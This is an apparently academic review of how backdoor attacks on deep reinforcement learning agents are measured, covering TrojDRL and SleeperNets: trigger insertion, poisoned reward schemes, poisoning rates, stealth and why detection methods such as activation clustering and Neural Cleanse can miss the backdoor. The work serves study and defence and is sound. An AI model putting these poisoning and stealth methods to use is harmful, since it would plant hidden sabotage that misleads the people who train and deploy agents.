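# Measuring success, stealth and cost of backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

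## How a backdoored agent is trained and what is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and the trained program is called the agent. A backdoor attack, also called a trojan attack, tampers with the training so that the agent behaves normally until a chosen signal appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. The first published measurements of such attacks, from 2019, used Atari video games, and later work added simulated robots.

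Judging such an attack requires measuring how reliably the signal activates the backdoor, how well the agent performs its task without the signal, how much training data the attacker altered, and whether the backdoor survives further training. Papers often use the same name for slightly different quantities, so the definitions need some care.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Training proceeds in time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, such as a game screen, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment answers with a reward $r_t$ and the next state. The rule for picking actions is the policy, $\pi$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. An episode runs from a starting state to an end such as "game over". What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

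$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of its original value.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) defines three more quantities that the training algorithms use. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice in that state. To implant a backdoor, an attacker has to make one particular action appear to have the highest advantage whenever the signal is present.

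### Three learners and how long they keep their data

The learner is the training algorithm that the victim runs. Most experiments use DQN, A2C or PPO. These algorithms differ in how long they keep training on a time step, which matters because the attacker alters only a few steps.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network), which takes in a state and estimates the action value $Q$ of each available action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. It stores each step in a replay memory as a record of state, action, reward and next state. The original version trained for ten million frames and kept the latest million. To update the network, the learner draws 32 records at random and moves each $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the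 reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The published algorithm adds one record and draws one such batch per time step, so it uses each record about 32 times on average before overwriting it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which refines DQN, lists the reuse of rare experience in more than one update as a benefit of replay. The same reuse applies to poisoned steps, which are also rare.

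A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), from the 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues, has no replay memory. It trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates $V$. Several copies of the agent play in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. Because the copies are in different situations at any moment, their data is varied, which stabilises training much as replay does for DQN; the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the same explanation. After a fixed number of actions, or at the end of an episode, the learner makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It uses each step only once. A2C is the synchronous version, in which all copies finish their steps before one joint update. Attack papers do not always distinguish between the two. *TrojDRL*, by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, describes an attack on A3C, but its code ran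 the Parallel Advantage Actor-Critic from *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a synchronous learner of the A2C type.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) sits between the two. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had the learner collect a batch with the current policy, go over it several times, discard it and collect afresh. On Atari they used 8 parallel copies of 128 steps each, which makes 1,024 steps, and went over them 3 times. On simulated robots they used 2,048 steps and 10 passes. Repeated passes over one batch can push the policy too far, so PPO limits the gain from any change. Write $\rho_t$ for the new policy's probability of the action taken, divided by the old policy's probability of it. The learner then maximises the average of

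$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising $\rho_t$ above 1.2 for a good action, or lowering it below 0.8 for a bad one, brings no further gain. PPO performs much worse without this limit. Across seven robot tasks, it averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

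Some robot experiments use a fourth learner, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Like DQN, it is off-policy, meaning it can learn from data collected with an older policy.

Storage time affects how often each algorithm trains on a poisoned step. If one training step in 4,000 carries the signal, about three in four of PPO's Atari batches contain no such step. When a batch does contain one, PPO trains on it three times and then discards it. A2C uses it once, while DQN uses it about 32 times over a long stretch of training. Longer storage alone doesn't establish that DQN is the easiest of the three to poison, because uniform replay repeats the clean steps just as often, so the proportion of poisoned data in the updates stays the same.

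### Atari and MuJoCo

The Atari test bed is an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console. The raw screen is 210 by 160 colour pixels. For DQN, Mnih and colleagues reduced it to an 84 by 84 grey image and stacked the last four images so that the network's input contains some motion. The agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as "left", "fire" and "do nothing"; the games in their paper had between 4 and 18. It chooses only once every few frames, and the emulator repeats the action in between, so one time step covers several frames. The PPO results on Atari, for example, come from 10 million time steps, or 40 million frames.

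MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Half Cheetah is a running body, Hopper is a single hopping leg, and Reacher is an arm that has to touch a target. The state is typically a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and the action is a list of forces to apply at the joints. Each force can take any value within a range, so the original DQN cannot be used, because its network needs one output per possible action. PPO's network instead outputs the mean of a bell curve for each joint, and the agent draws its action from these curves. A MuJoCo agent will therefore practically never produce an attacker's chosen action exactly, so an attack has to count as successful when the action is close enough to the chosen one.

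### The trigger and the attacker's two aims

The signal that activates a backdoor is the trigger. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, write its insertion into a state as

$$\tilde{s} = (1-m) \circ s + m \circ \Delta$$

where $m$ is a mask with 1 at the positions to overwrite and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta$ holds the values to write there, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The result $\tilde{s}$ is a triggered state. In the TrojDRL experiments the trigger was a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of the screen. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, who also tried their attack on TD3, simply appended an extra number to the state in their MuJoCo tasks. The target action, $a^+$, is what the attacker wants the agent to do in a triggered state. In those MuJoCo tasks it was −1 for every component of the action, which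 made the simulated bodies fall over or stop moving.

During training, the attacker inserts the trigger into a small share of states and alters the associated data, most often the rewards, so that the target action appears to yield a high return in those states. The agent then trains as usual and learns to take the target action when the trigger is present, in addition to learning its normal task.

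The attacker has two aims that pull against each other. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, state them as optimisation problems and prove, under assumptions, that their attack meets both in the limit. Let $\pi^+$ be the backdoored policy, $\pi$ a policy from unpoisoned training, $\delta(s)$ the state $s$ with the trigger inserted, and $M$ the original task:

$$\text{success: } \max\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big] \qquad \text{stealth: } \min\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,|V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

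Kiourti and colleagues had instead measured success by how far the backdoored agent scores below an unpoisoned agent when both face the trigger. This definition also covers untargeted attacks, which make the agent act more or less at random and have no target action to count. Kiourti and colleagues added a condition that later papers mostly leave out: the unpoisoned agent should score about the same with the trigger as without it. Otherwise the trigger might simply be an obstruction that confuses any agent.

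### The measures, with one invented example

Suppose an unpoisoned agent averages 400 points in an Atari game, while a backdoored agent averages 388 without the trigger and 20 with the trigger on screen throughout. The attacker inserted the trigger into 20,000 of 80 million training steps. Both agents and their figures, here and below, are invented.

Clean return is the average total reward per episode when no trigger is present. With $G_i$ for the total reward in episode $i$,

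$$J(\pi^+) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i$$

Here the benign return, as many papers call it, is 388. Formulas often write it as a value $V$, which strictly includes the discount, but published figures such as 17,000 for the game Q\*bert are on the scale of the plain game score. The timing of the measurement also matters. The SleeperNets paper tracks return during training because the victim watches that curve. The 2026 paper by Rathbun and colleagues averages over 100 episodes and five seeds, where a seed is the random starting point of one training run.

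The clean-return ratio divides this by the unpoisoned agent's figure:

$$\frac{J(\pi^+)}{J(\pi)} = \frac{388}{400} = 97\%$$

The benign return ratio (BRR), also called clean data accuracy (CDA), is the poisoned agent's score without the trigger as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's score. Whether a 3% loss is meaningful depends on how much scores vary between seeds. In the 2026 experiments, unpoisoned agents averaged 476.5 on Breakout with a standard deviation of 9.4, so a 3% loss, about 14 points, would be slightly noticeable. On Pacman the mean was 628.7 and the standard deviation 236.5, so a 3% loss would be too small to detect. The SleeperNets tables also cap the ratio at 100%, which hides any case where the poisoned agent did better.

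The ratio does not work for negative scores. On Reacher, where scores are below zero, unpoisoned agents averaged −5.4 and agents under one attack averaged −15.8. The ratio would be 293%, even though the attacked agents did about three times worse. For such tasks, the only sensible choice is to report the raw returns, as the paper with these results does.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action, or the average probability that it does:

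$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^+] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the invented agent takes the target action in 950 of 1,000 triggered frames, its ASR is 95%. The two versions agree when the agent samples its actions from the policy, but differ when it always takes the most probable action. For example, if the policy gives $a^+$ a probability of 0.6 in every triggered state, the ASR is 60% by average probability and 100% by count. For continuous actions, the 2026 paper counts a success when every component of the action lies within 0.2 of the target.

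ASR also depends on which states are tested. For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues let the agent play a clean episode, then inserted the trigger into every state and computed the probability of the target action in each. The episode therefore never reached the states that the target action would have led to. Vyas and colleagues counted target actions during episodes with the trigger, which do reach those states. For physical robots, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) instead defines ASR as the fraction of whole trials in which the robot carries out the target behaviour after observing the trigger patch.

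An ASR also needs a base rate, because an unpoisoned agent takes the target action some of the time anyway. In a game with four actions, choosing blindly gives each of them 25%. Some actions are also popular for good reason, or harmless. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, note that a Breakout player can very often stand still for several steps at no cost, so "do nothing" is an easy target there. The proper comparison gives the unpoisoned agent the same triggered frames:

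$$\text{base rate} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big]$$

If the unpoisoned agent takes the target action in 300 of the 1,000 frames, the backdoor accounts for 65 of the backdoored agent's 95 percentage points. The largest possible increase was 70 points, so the backdoor achieved about 93% of it. If the backdoored agent had also taken the target action in 30% of frames, the attack would have had no measurable effect, even though its success rate would have been 30%.

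Few papers report how often an unpoisoned agent takes the target action. The main results tables for SleeperNets and for the 2025 and 2026 attacks compare clean returns with those of unpoisoned agents, or list them alongside, but omit this rate. The omission hardly matters when the ASR is 100% on an action that would be foolish in most states, but it matters a great deal when the ASR is middling. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), which studies agents that learn by copying recorded behaviour, does describe its result against a baseline, reporting that the rate at which the trigger produced the "gas" action rose from chance to about 100%.

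Score drop under trigger measures the damage. With $J_\delta$ for the average return when the trigger is present,

$$\text{score drop} = \frac{J(\pi^+) - J_\delta(\pi^+)}{J(\pi^+)} = \frac{388 - 20}{388} \approx 95\%$$

Vyas and colleagues call this measure the attack effectiveness rate (AER) and, as here, compare the agent with its own clean episodes. The performance gap in TrojDRL instead compares it with a normally trained agent, which would give a drop of 380 points rather than 368 in the example. Both drops round to 95%, but the two measures diverge when poisoning has lowered the clean return. Negative scores are again a problem. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a fall from best to worst counts as a 200% drop.

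The example's ASR and score drop are both 95% only by coincidence. An agent that stands still in Breakout whenever the trigger briefly appears has a high ASR but may lose no points. An untargeted attack has no ASR to report but can still ruin the score.

Time to failure, another measure from TrojDRL, is the number of consecutive triggered states before the agent fails, for instance by losing a life. If the backdoored agent loses a life after 30 triggered frames on average and the unpoisoned agent after 600, the attacker needs to keep the trigger on screen only briefly. When a paper reports this measure for both agents, as TrojDRL does, the unpoisoned agent provides a baseline, which the score drop over a whole episode lacks.

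The poisoning rate is the share of training time steps into which the attacker inserts the trigger:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{triggered training steps}}{\text{all training steps}} = \frac{20{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000} = 0.025\%$$

The poisoning rate depends on whether the denominator counts frames or steps. If the 80 million were frames and the agent acted on every fourth one, there would be 20 million steps and the rate would be 0.1%. $\beta$ also doesn't always include every step the attacker altered. The 2026 attack sometimes replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a few steps after a triggered state. On Hopper, this affected 0.3% of steps, on top of a poisoning rate of 1%.

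Persistence is the part of the attack success rate that remains after further training on clean data:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

If clean training lowers the invented agent's ASR from 95% to 76%, persistence is 80%. Subtracting the 30% base rate from both figures gives 46/65, or 71%. The uncorrected ratio could not fall much below 32%, even if the backdoor were entirely gone, unless the further training also changed how often an ordinary agent takes that action. *BACKDOORL* (2021), an attack on agents that compete against each other, reports that fine-tuning could not completely remove its backdoor, which is persistence in this sense. One attack by Vyas and colleagues "survives" retraining in a different sense, because it sits in a piece of the training software. Every new round of training with that software implants the backdoor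 again, so the further training was never clean.

### Equal clean return is only one kind of stealth

Most papers count an attack as stealthy if the backdoored agent's clean return matches that of an unpoisoned agent. This is a reasonable minimum, since a victim who sees a poor score will not deploy the agent. But it is weaker than the formal aim, because the stealth formula above averages the absolute difference in value over all states, while the published figure is one average score per agent. A backdoored agent can match that score by playing worse in some situations and better in others. Rathbun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the most relevant definition of stealth varies with the application, and say they compare clean returns because that definition is the best established.

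A victim who can inspect the training data can also look for the poisoned steps themselves, which are harder to detect when $\beta$ is low. Kiourti and colleagues tried to separate poisoned from clean states by clustering the network's internal activations, but with only 0.025% of states poisoned, the method formed no separate cluster for them. Lowering $\beta$ also makes the original task easier to learn, but it may reduce attack success. Raising $\beta$ tends to have the opposite effects.

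Poisoned rewards can expose an attack in the training log even when the agent has a perfect clean return and very few steps are poisoned. Every environment has a smallest and a largest possible reward, and some attacks write in values far outside that range. The 2025 paper describes a one-line check that flags any reward below the environment's minimum or above its maximum. It raises no false alarms, because an unpoisoned reward always falls within the range. Many training programs also clip rewards routinely. The original Atari version of DQN turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1, which would shrink an oversized poisoned reward even if nobody suspected an attack.

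The measures above don't capture how conspicuous the trigger is. A grey square in the corner of an Atari screen is plain to anyone who looks at the frames, and an extra number at the end of a MuJoCo state changes the length of the input. The 2026 attack paper uses the extra number deliberately, to compare attacks rather than trigger designs. The exact pattern may not matter much for effectiveness. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defences, tried four different patterns of 4 by 4 pixels on backdoored agents, and average scores fell from between 0.94 and 1 to around zero with every one of them. A trigger can also be less conspicuous than a patch. *BACKDOORL* describes earlier work on traffic control in which the trigger was another car speeding up or slowing down.

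## The first Atari measurements, TrojDRL 2019–2020

Most of the measures defined above come from TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2019 and presented in revised form at the Design Automation Conference in 2020. The conference version covers five Atari games: Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber. The figures below come from that version unless otherwise noted.

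### One poisoned state in 4,000

The victim learned with the parallel advantage actor-critic mentioned earlier. In the settings from *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the learner runs 32 copies of the game in parallel and updates the network after every five steps, so each update uses 160 states. Each action lasts four frames. Kiourti and colleagues trained their agents for 80 million states, which is 320 million frames at that setting.

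For a targeted attack, which aims at a particular action, *TrojDRL* inserted the grey patch into 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%, at regular intervals. If the experiment used the published settings, only about one update in 25 contained a poisoned state. The backdoor failed to take hold when all 20,000 poisoned states came at the start, in the middle or at the end of training. *BadRL* (2024), by Cui, Han and colleagues, later used the 0.025% rate as the baseline for its own, sparser attack.

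Kiourti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A strong attacker runs the training, as a dishonest cloud provider might, and can change the states, the rewards and the agent's actions. A weak attacker has tampered only with the environment, for example by hacking the simulator, and can change the states and rewards but not the actions. Neither may alter the network or the learning algorithm. A strong attacker can make the agent try the target action in a triggered state, while a weak one has to wait until the agent happens to try it.

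In the targeted attacks, the poisoned reward was 1 for the target action and −1 for any other, the two ends of the range to which Kiourti and colleagues normalised all rewards. A Breakout run that used only the reward of 1 failed. The advantage $A = Q - V$ explains why. If later rewards are ignored and every triggered state the agent meets gives a reward of 1, the agent learns to value triggered states at 1. The target action's advantage is then $1 - 1 = 0$, so training does not push the policy towards it. If half of the triggered states give 1 and half give −1, the average value is 0 and the target action has an advantage of 1.

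### Three conditions, and why the third one matters

Write $\pi$ for the unpoisoned policy, $\pi^+$ for the backdoored one, $J$ for average return without the trigger and $J_\delta$ for average return with it. Kiourti and colleagues ask for three things:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi^+)| < \epsilon_1$$

$$J_\delta(\pi) - J_\delta(\pi^+) \ \text{as large as possible}$$

$$|J(\pi) - J_\delta(\pi)| < \epsilon_2$$

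In words, the backdoored agent plays about as well as a normal one when the trigger is absent and much worse than a normal one when it is present, and the trigger makes little difference to the normal agent. TrojDRL gives no values for the tolerances $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$.

Even the first condition takes some work to meet. Kiourti and colleagues mention another team's attack on agents with memory, in which the backdoor sometimes activated on clean inputs and lowered performance.

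The third condition is a control. Its role becomes clear when one takes the simplest measure of damage, the backdoored agent's own score drop, and splits it up:

$$J(\pi^+) - J_\delta(\pi^+) = \underbrace{[J(\pi^+) - J(\pi)]}_{\text{cost of poisoning}} + \underbrace{[J(\pi) - J_\delta(\pi)]}_{\text{trigger as obstruction}} + \underbrace{[J_\delta(\pi) - J_\delta(\pi^+)]}_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The equation always holds because the added terms cancel. The first condition keeps the first bracket small, the third condition keeps the second bracket small, and the remainder is what the attacker wants to maximise. The invented agent from before scores 388 without the trigger and 20 with it, a drop of 368 points, while an unpoisoned agent scores 400 without the trigger. If the unpoisoned agent still scores 395 with the trigger on screen, the split is −12 + 5 + 375, and the backdoor accounts for almost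 all of the drop. If the patch happens to cover something important and the unpoisoned agent falls to 150, the split is −12 + 250 + 130, and the backdoor contributes only 130 points. The total drop is 368 in both cases, so readers cannot distinguish them if a paper reports only the drop.

In the conference version of TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues state that the trigger doesn't influence their control, the standard unpoisoned model, but add that the figure does not show this. Their tables can't confirm the claim because they report the control's results only with the patch on screen, with no results without the patch for comparison.

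The limited evidence on whether the patch disrupts an unpoisoned agent comes from comparing those figures with the same learner's published clean scores for whole games. With the patch on screen, the unpoisoned agent still averaged 250 points in Breakout and 7,890 in Q\*bert before losing a life. The published scores are between 470 and 565 for Breakout and about 17,000 for Q\*bert, so the patch cannot have impaired its play much in these games. The results for Seaquest and Space Invaders are harder to interpret. The agent earned 220 points in Seaquest and 161 in Space Invaders before losing a life, compared with published whole-game scores of about 1,750 for Seaquest and between 1,080 and 1,430 for Space Invaders. Each of these trials began at a random point and may have covered only part of a life, so the low scores don't show that the patch disrupted play either.

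Later work mostly dropped the condition on how an unpoisoned policy behaves under the trigger. Cui and colleagues require only that the backdoored policy take the target action under the trigger and match the optimal policy without it. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defences that still uses TrojDRL's 3 by 3 patch as its example of a trigger, has the same two requirements in its definition. In the 2025 attack paper by Rathbun and colleagues, a table of DQN results gives the unpoisoned agent's clean return but marks its attack success rate "N/a". Measuring that rate would take only a few more episodes with the trigger inserted.

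A partial substitute is to design a trigger that cannot occur naturally, as Rathbun and colleagues did in their 2024 experiments. For a Bitcoin trading task, they added a separate on/off input to the agent's observations, because altering a real input such as the price might have made the target action the right response. They note that this would have made the attack closer to an adversarial example, an input crafted to mislead an ordinary network. For a simulated car, they made the distance sensors report four objects of one type, though the task contains only one such object.

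This deals with the worry that the target action might be correct in the altered state, but it doesn't establish that an unpoisoned agent would carry on as usual. A car that suddenly senses objects on all four sides may well react even without a backdoor. The extra input could also affect an unpoisoned agent. If that input was always 0 during training, the network received no signal for adjusting the connections from it, so switching it to 1 feeds their random starting values into the calculation. The effect is probably small in most cases, but it would be better to measure it.

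### How often, how soon and at what cost

In all five games, the agents under targeted attack took the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states. Kiourti and colleagues report a single range for strong and weak attackers. They don't say which action was the target in each game or how often an unpoisoned agent would have chosen it. Other teams that ran the attack on different tasks often got far lower rates.

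The more original measure is time to failure. The experimenters picked a random state, switched the trigger on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. They also recorded the points it gained in that time. The table gives the average number of states, with the average points in brackets. All four columns, including the one for the unpoisoned agent, were measured with the trigger on screen.

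| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 (1) | 27 (1) | 32 (2) | 822 (250) |
| Q\*bert | 34 (70) | 35 (658) | 68 (965) | 570 (7,890) |
| Seaquest | 33 (10) | 40 (7) | 124 (32) | 274 (220) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (2) | 140 (13) | 102 (50) | 221 (161) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (0) | 483 (0) | 446 (0) | 664 (13,870) |

Breakout is the clearest case. At four frames per state and 60 frames per second, 24 states last about 1.6 seconds, while the unpoisoned agent kept the ball in play for about 55 seconds. Kiourti and colleagues point out that about 20 states pass between hits, so a triggered agent typically misses the next ball or the one after. No attack could make the agent fail much sooner, because the ball needs time to fall. Ranking the three attacks by their 24, 27 and 32 states would therefore be a mistake, especially with standard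 deviations of 15 to 22.

In Crazy Climber, where the player scores by climbing a skyscraper, the attack shows clearly in the score but not in the time to failure. The unpoisoned agent scores 13,870 points, and all three backdoored agents score 0. The average time to failure falls from 664 states to between 423 and 483, but the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages (479 for the unpoisoned agent, 384 to 480 for the others). Kiourti and colleagues don't report the number of trials, and with this much spread, it would take roughly 30 to 50 per agent before differences of this size exceeded two standard errors. The triggered agent evidently stops climbing, so it earns no points, but it doesn't fall much sooner than usual because hanging on the wall isn't immediately fatal.

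The two measures are not independent, however. An agent that dies early has less time to score, so some of the lost points only repeat what the time to failure has already shown. A rough correction is to ask how many points the backdoored agent would have gained in its shorter life at the unpoisoned agent's usual rate:

$$\text{expected points} = \text{states survived} \times \frac{\text{unpoisoned agent's points}}{\text{unpoisoned agent's states}}$$

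For Crazy Climber under the strong attack, this gives $423 \times 13{,}870 / 664$, or about 8,800 points, but the agent actually scored 0. Nearly two thirds of the lost score comes from the agent no longer climbing, and the rest from its shorter life. For Breakout, the expected score is 7 points and the actual score is 1, so the agent's shorter life explains almost all of the loss.

In Q\*bert, the correction reveals a difference between two targeted attacks that otherwise look alike. The strong and weak attacks have nearly the same time to failure, 34 and 35 states, and both make the agent take the target action almost every time. But the agent gained 70 points under one and 658 under the other, when at its usual rate it would have gained a little under 500 in either case. Under the untargeted attack it gained 965 points, compared with about 940 at the usual rate, so on average it scored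 about as fast as a healthy agent until it lost a life. These comparisons are tentative because the standard deviations are larger than the averages (1,176 points for the weak attack and 1,220 for the untargeted one).

Cui and colleagues argue more generally that a success rate alone cannot measure an attack on a reinforcement learning agent, because one action affects everything that comes after it, unlike one wrong label from an image classifier. They also point out that TrojDRL's test assumes the attacker keeps the trigger on until the agent fails. Time to failure measures how long that takes, which is little help in judging an attacker who can show the trigger only occasionally.

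### Measuring an attack that has no target

To train an agent to act at random under the trigger, Kiourti and colleagues replaced the action in each poisoned state with a random one and gave a reward of 1 regardless of the action. Every action in a triggered state then looks equally good, as in the advantage calculation above, but here the attacker wants this result. Replacing actions requires a strong attacker, so the untargeted column in the table applies to the strong attacker.

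There is no attack success rate to report, because no single action counts as a success. Counting how often the agent takes one chosen action would not show whether the attack worked. In Breakout, which has four actions, a perfectly successful attack would make the agent take each one about 25% of the time, and an agent without a backdoor might also take one of them that often.

What one can compare is the whole distribution of actions with and without the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues plotted both for an untargeted Crazy Climber agent, which has nine actions to choose from. With the trigger present, no single action dominated. They add that the triggered distribution is hard to recognise as abnormal for someone who doesn't already know what the clean one looks like. A single number for this would be the total variation distance, averaged over states:

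$$D = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi^+(a \mid \delta(s)) - \pi^+(a \mid s)\big|\Big]$$

This measure is 0 if the trigger never changes the agent's action and 1 if it always does. TrojDRL does not report it, and the evidence for the untargeted attacks is time to failure and points.

From these results, Kiourti and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are as effective as targeted ones. This holds for Breakout and Crazy Climber, but seems too strong for Seaquest, where the untargeted agent survived 124 states compared with 33 and 40 for the targeted agents, and for Q\*bert, where it survived twice as long. The untargeted attacks also required poisoning between 80,000 and 320,000 training states depending on the game (0.1% to 0.4%), which is 4 to 16 times as many as the targeted attacks. Kiourti and colleagues don't explain this difference, but a plausible reason is that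 the learner has to see every action rewarded in triggered states, not just one.

In return, the untargeted attack gives the attacker a backdoor that is harder to find. Neural Cleanse, a defence developed for image classifiers, needs no training data. For each possible output, it searches the trained network for a small pattern that would push the network towards that output. On the targeted Breakout agent, it recovered a pattern close to the real patch. On the untargeted agent, it returned four different patterns, one per action, and none of them was the trigger. This result comes from one game and was judged by eye, so it supports little more than the claim that the defence can fail. It does suggest that any report of stealth should state whether the attack was targeted, since the two agents could have identical clean returns and still differ in how easily an inspector finds the backdoor.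 Rathbun and colleagues nevertheless describe targeted attacks as the current standard, because these give the attacker direct control over what the agent does.

### More poison can cost the attacker the clean return

The conference version contains no table of clean returns. Kiourti and colleagues write that their backdoored agents reach state-of-the-art scores when the trigger is absent, and they show the training curve of a successful attack on Breakout as an example. Readers therefore cannot calculate a clean-return ratio for the five games, although near-equal clean return is the first of the three conditions.

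In one Breakout run, Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 1 million of the 80 million states (1.25%), and the agent failed to learn the game at all. Poisoning this heavily is not stealthy, because anyone can see that the agent plays badly without looking for a trigger.

TrojDRL doesn't explain why poisoning only 1.25% of the data was so harmful, but the frequency of poisoned states suggests a possible reason. With 160 states per update, 1 million poisoned states put an average of two in every update, compared with one in every 25 updates for 20,000 poisoned states. Rewards in Breakout are also sparse. A competent player hits the ball about once in 20 states and earns points only when it breaks bricks, while the attacker inserted a reward of 1 or −1 every 80 states on average. Early in training, when the agent still misses most balls, the false rewards may well have outnumbered the real ones.

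The researchers report that the untargeted attacks poisoned up to 320,000 states in some games without spoiling the clean score. So the limit on poisoning for this learner may lie between 0.4% and 1.25% of states, but the games and the poisoned rewards differ between those runs, and the upper figure comes from Breakout alone.

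## SleeperNets 2024 and the 100% success rate

In the TrojDRL experiments, an agent in a triggered state received a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for any other, regardless of what was happening in the game. In a paper posted in May 2024 and presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Rathbun and colleagues argue that fixed rewards of this kind cannot work on every task. Their attack, SleeperNets, adjusts the reward to the situation. On all six tasks they tried, the backdoored agents took the target action in 100% of triggered states and kept at least 96.5% of their clean return. Both numbers depend a good deal on how the researchers measured them.

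### The two aims as formulas

The success formula averages the probability of the target action over triggered states and over the policies that training might produce, since two runs of the same learner end with different policies. The attacker influences the policy only by altering the task. In the altered task, $M'$, some states carry the trigger and some rewards differ, and the learner looks for a good policy for $M'$. The attack works if every policy that does well on $M'$ also takes the target action when the trigger is present and performs well on the original task.

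The stealth formula uses absolute differences in value, so gains in one state cannot offset losses in another. Neither of the 2024 formulas specifies how much weight each state should get. In their 2025 paper, Rathbun and colleagues weight all states equally, including those an agent would reach only by playing badly, but the experiments tested a narrower set of states.

### Two small tasks on which fixed rewards fail

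Rathbun and colleagues support their argument against fixed rewards with two invented tasks, one for success and one for stealth.

In the task about success, the agent begins in a state with two actions. The target action ends the episode. The alternative, $a_1$, leads to a state called Survive, where the agent stays forever. The original task pays nothing anywhere. Now let every triggered state pay $c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. If the starting state carries the trigger, the target action brings $c$ and nothing more. Choosing $a_1$ costs $c$, but the agent lives on and collects another $c$ each time the trigger appears in Survive. With a share $\beta$ of later states triggered, the two choices are worth

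$$Q(a^+) = c \qquad\qquad Q(a_1) = -c + \beta c\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

and $a_1$ is better whenever $\gamma > 2/(2+\beta)$. Raising $c$ doesn't help the attacker, because it scales both sides equally.

The paper puts the threshold at $\gamma > 1/2$, but its sum credits the agent with $c$ at every step, which assumes the trigger is always present. With the trigger in 0.5% of states, the threshold is about 0.9975, which is above the common setting of 0.99. The proof's conclusion still holds because it needs only one value of $\gamma$ at which the attack fails, but the example is further from ordinary training than the published threshold suggests. The problem is more realistic when the task also has ordinary rewards. If surviving also earned 1 point per step, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ survival alone would be worth about 99 points, and with the trigger in 0.5% of states $c$ would have to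 be around 65 before the target action was worth more. The right $c$ depends on the task and the state.

In the task about stealth, two routes lead to a finish with reward $c$, and one route is a step longer. An unpoisoned agent takes the short route because discounting makes an earlier reward worth more. Under poisoning, each state along the way may carry the trigger, and an agent that has learned the target action receives $c$ there. The extra step therefore adds $\beta c$ on average, while delaying the finish loses $(1-\gamma)c$, so the agent prefers the long route when $\gamma > 1-\beta$. It then takes the long route even when no trigger is present, which lowers its clean return. At $\beta = 0.5\%$, this requires a $\gamma$ above 0.995 if the poisoned and real rewards are equal, as they are in this example. If the poisoned reward is a little over twice the real one, the agent already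 prefers the long route at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### What the theorems guarantee

SleeperNets changes rewards in two places. In a triggered state it subtracts the discounted value of whatever comes next, so the future drops out of the agent's calculation:

$$Q(\delta(s), a) = \mathbf{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s') = \mathbf{1}[a = a^+]$$

In a triggered state, the target action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, regardless of what happens next. The attack also adjusts the reward on the previous step so that reaching a triggered state is worth the same as reaching its clean version. The agent therefore gains nothing by staying where triggers might appear.

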